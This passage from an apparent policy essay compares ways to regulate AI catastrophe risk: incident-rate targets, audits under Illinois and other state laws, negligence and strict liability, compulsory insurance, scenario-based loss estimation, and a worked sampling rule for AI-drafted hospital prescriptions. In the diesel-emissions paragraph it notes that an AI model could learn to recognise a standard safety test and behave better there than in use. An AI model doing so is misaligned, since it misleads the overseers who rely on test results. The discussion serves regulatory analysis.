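Outcome targets work well when harm is frequent and easy to count, and someone measures how much the system is used. Human drivers would have about eight serious crashes over the distance Waymo's cars now cover in a quarter. Suppose a regulator set the limit at the human rate and penalised the company for 14 or more serious crashes in a quarter. A fleet exactly at the limit would be penalised in about 3% of quarters. A fleet five times over the limit would expect 40 crashes and would almost certainly be penalised, whereas the developer five times over the catastrophe limit escaped detection 37% of the time.

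Such a target also lets the company choose the cheapest way to meet it. A limit on serious crashes covers every cause and doesn't need rewriting when the technology changes, whereas a rule requiring a particular sensor might be out of date in two years and would do nothing about crashes with other causes.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied why performance-based regulation often disappoints. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), he argued that its popularity rested more on theory than on evidence. Its success depends on whether a regulator can specify, measure and monitor the outcome it cares about. If any of these is too difficult, the regulator has to use a substitute, and companies will aim at that instead.

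His best-known example is diesel emissions. *The Law of the Test*, by Coglianese and Jennifer Nash (2017), describes how engine makers met American pollution limits in the official test while their vehicles polluted much more on the road. Truck engine makers did this in the 1990s, and Volkswagen did it later with software that detected the test and switched on the full emission controls. In normal driving, some Volkswagen cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A limit on how often an AI model gives harmful answers in a standard test would have the same weakness, and a model could learn to recognise the test without being programmed to.

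A different problem arises when failures take years to appear. In 1991 New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with requirements such as keeping water out. Builders adopted new designs and materials that seemed to meet the requirement, and inspectors approved them. Many of the houses rotted from the inside over the following years. A 2009 report for the government estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, with repairs likely to cost NZ$11 billion. The outcome was clear and easy to measure, but builders had repeated the mistake in thousands of homes before anyone could measure it.

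A target for small incidents can also distract from catastrophes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken its improving rate of personal injuries for evidence that the refinery's processes were safe. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded and killed 11 workers on the same day that company executives were visiting to celebrate its seven years without a lost-time injury. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions. An AI developer could similarly meet its target by reducing the rate of rude or mistaken answers, while its model remained just as likely to help someone make a pathogen.

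In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and David Lazer recommended that regulators require companies to analyse their own risks and write plans to control them when the regulator can't easily measure the harm. Coglianese and Colton Crum applied this approach to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), arguing that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed rules. The three state laws largely follow this approach, because each developer writes its own framework and must then comply with it.

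### What the alternatives need to know

A law can require a plan without requiring anyone to measure the probability of a catastrophe, but someone still has to decide whether the plan is good enough. Auditors, courts and insurers each have to make a version of that judgment.

| Instrument | What someone must know about the probability | How it can fail for a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Process duties | Whether the risk is "foreseeable and material" | The developer follows a weak plan |
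| Audits | Nothing, if the auditor checks only compliance | The auditor confirms that the developer followed a weak plan |
| Liability for negligence | Roughly how much a precaution would have reduced it | The developer can't pay, or nobody traces the harm to it |
| Liability without fault | Nothing for the court, but the developer must estimate it to choose precautions | The developer can't pay, or nobody traces the harm to it |
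| Insurance | Enough to set a price | Insurers have no loss data, and many claims may arrive at once |
| Incident-rate target | Whether it is above or below the limit | A clean record is likely either way |

The Illinois audits illustrate the second row. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for its framework and disclosures, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. An auditor can do this well without judging whether a catastrophe is likely. The audit is still useful because outsiders have no reason to rely on a framework that the developer doesn't follow.

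Liability works differently, because it lets a court wait until the harm has happened. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented:

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. A court that applies the formula to a catastrophe has to estimate P after the event, when everyone knows that it happened and the risk seems obvious in hindsight. Liability without fault spares the court this estimate. The developer pays for any harm it causes, so in theory it will take every precaution that is worth its cost.

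The theory fails if the developer can't pay for the harm it causes, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and a precaution costing $50 million a year would reduce the yearly probability of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would save society an average of $1 billion a year but the developer only $10 million, because the developer can't lose more than it owns. A developer that considered only its own losses would not pay for the precaution.

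*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes a way to make developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still can. When a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. But this brings back the problem that liability seemed to avoid, because the court would have to estimate the chance that the smaller incident could have become a catastrophe, and it would have no more data than anyone else.

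Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, so that there would be money to pay claims and an insurer would have a reason to supervise the developer. But an insurer has to set its price in advance. If the yearly probability of a $1 billion claim could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the expected yearly payout could be anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million. An insurer may go bankrupt if it charges $100,000 a year, but it may find no customers at $10 million.

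Trout and colleagues report that most insurance for AI agents is currently "silent", meaning that existing policies cover the agents' mistakes only because they don't exclude them. Insurers have not priced this risk, and some are starting to exclude it. Three companies also supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from many customers at once. Insurers normally use premiums from unaffected customers to pay claims, but if a faulty model caused a $1 billion claim from each of 30 customers, there might be few unaffected customers left.

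The report mainly proposes using test results from AI systems to make up for the shortage of loss data. It expects policies to cover losses in the billions of dollars by 2030, if insurers cooperate. For the largest risks, it suggests a mutual insurer owned by the model developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens) and government support. Congress provided such support in 2002, when it agreed to share the largest terrorism losses after insurers withdrew cover following the attacks of 11 September 2001. For nuclear accidents, American law requires reactor operators to contribute to a common fund and caps their total liability at about $16 billion. These arrangements help compensate victims, but they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and a cap on liability weakens the operator's incentive to prevent one.

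In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that insurers estimate losses from catastrophes that have never happened. Their model is the American terrorism insurance programme, in which insurers estimate what they would have to pay in detailed imaginary attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium over about 10 kilometres. For AI, one team would write such scenarios and another, working independently, would estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams would repeat the process to reduce the number of possible catastrophes that nobody has imagined.

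This would help regulators find gaps in a developer's plan, and a detailed scenario can also reduce a fear by showing how many steps would have to go wrong. But the question about the Atlanta bomb is only about the size of the losses, which insurers can estimate because they know what buildings they cover and what repairs cost. The probability is harder to estimate, and the proposal leaves it to the underwriters' judgement. Carpenter and his co-authors support their method with a mathematical model but accept that it can't remove the deep uncertainty about AI.

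### Writing a target that someone could enforce

A legislature that wants an incident-rate target for a more frequent harm has to settle several things that existing AI laws leave open. It needs to define what to count, and over what exposure and period. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for this: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. An enforceable target also needs a reporting duty, a confidence level with a burden of proof, and a rule for new versions.

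Take an AI system that drafts prescriptions in a hospital, with a limit of one dangerous draft per 1,000.

| Term | Possible rule for AI-drafted prescriptions |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A draft that would probably cause serious harm if nobody corrected it |
| Exposure | Number of drafts, by type of ward |
| Reporting duty | Independent pharmacists check a random sample of 10,000 drafts |
| Confidence level and burden of proof | The developer must show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit |
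| Review period | Every six months |
| New versions | A retrained model needs a new sample before doctors rely on it |

Sampling replaces voluntary reports, so the developer can't improve its result by leaving errors unreported. The pharmacists will still miss some errors, and the regulator can measure how many by hiding known errors among the drafts. Suppose the pharmacists find 80% of those. If the rate of dangerous drafts were exactly at the limit, the sample would contain 10 on average and the pharmacists would find 8. They would find three or fewer only about 4% of the time, so the developer passes if they find no more than three.

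A system with a quarter of the permitted rate would pass about 86% of the time, and one with twice the permitted rate about once in 10,000 attempts. The regulator could raise the 86% figure by checking more drafts. It would also have to limit how often the developer can try again, because if a developer submitted ten versions that were all exactly at the permitted rate, at least one would pass 35% of the time. The rule should therefore count failed attempts or require a larger sample after each one.

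The law needs to define a new version as carefully as it sets the limit. If every small change requires another 10,000 checks, the developer may delay a repair that would make patients safer. But the developer could replace the whole model and keep the old result if the law required new checks only when the name changed. A reasonable rule would require a full sample after the system is retrained or gains new permissions, and a smaller one after a change that can only block drafts.

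A legislature could specify the same six terms for a catastrophe. It could take the outcome from California's law and measure exposure in years of operation. But even showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than one catastrophe in ten years requires 30 years of operation without one, and developers replace their models every few months.
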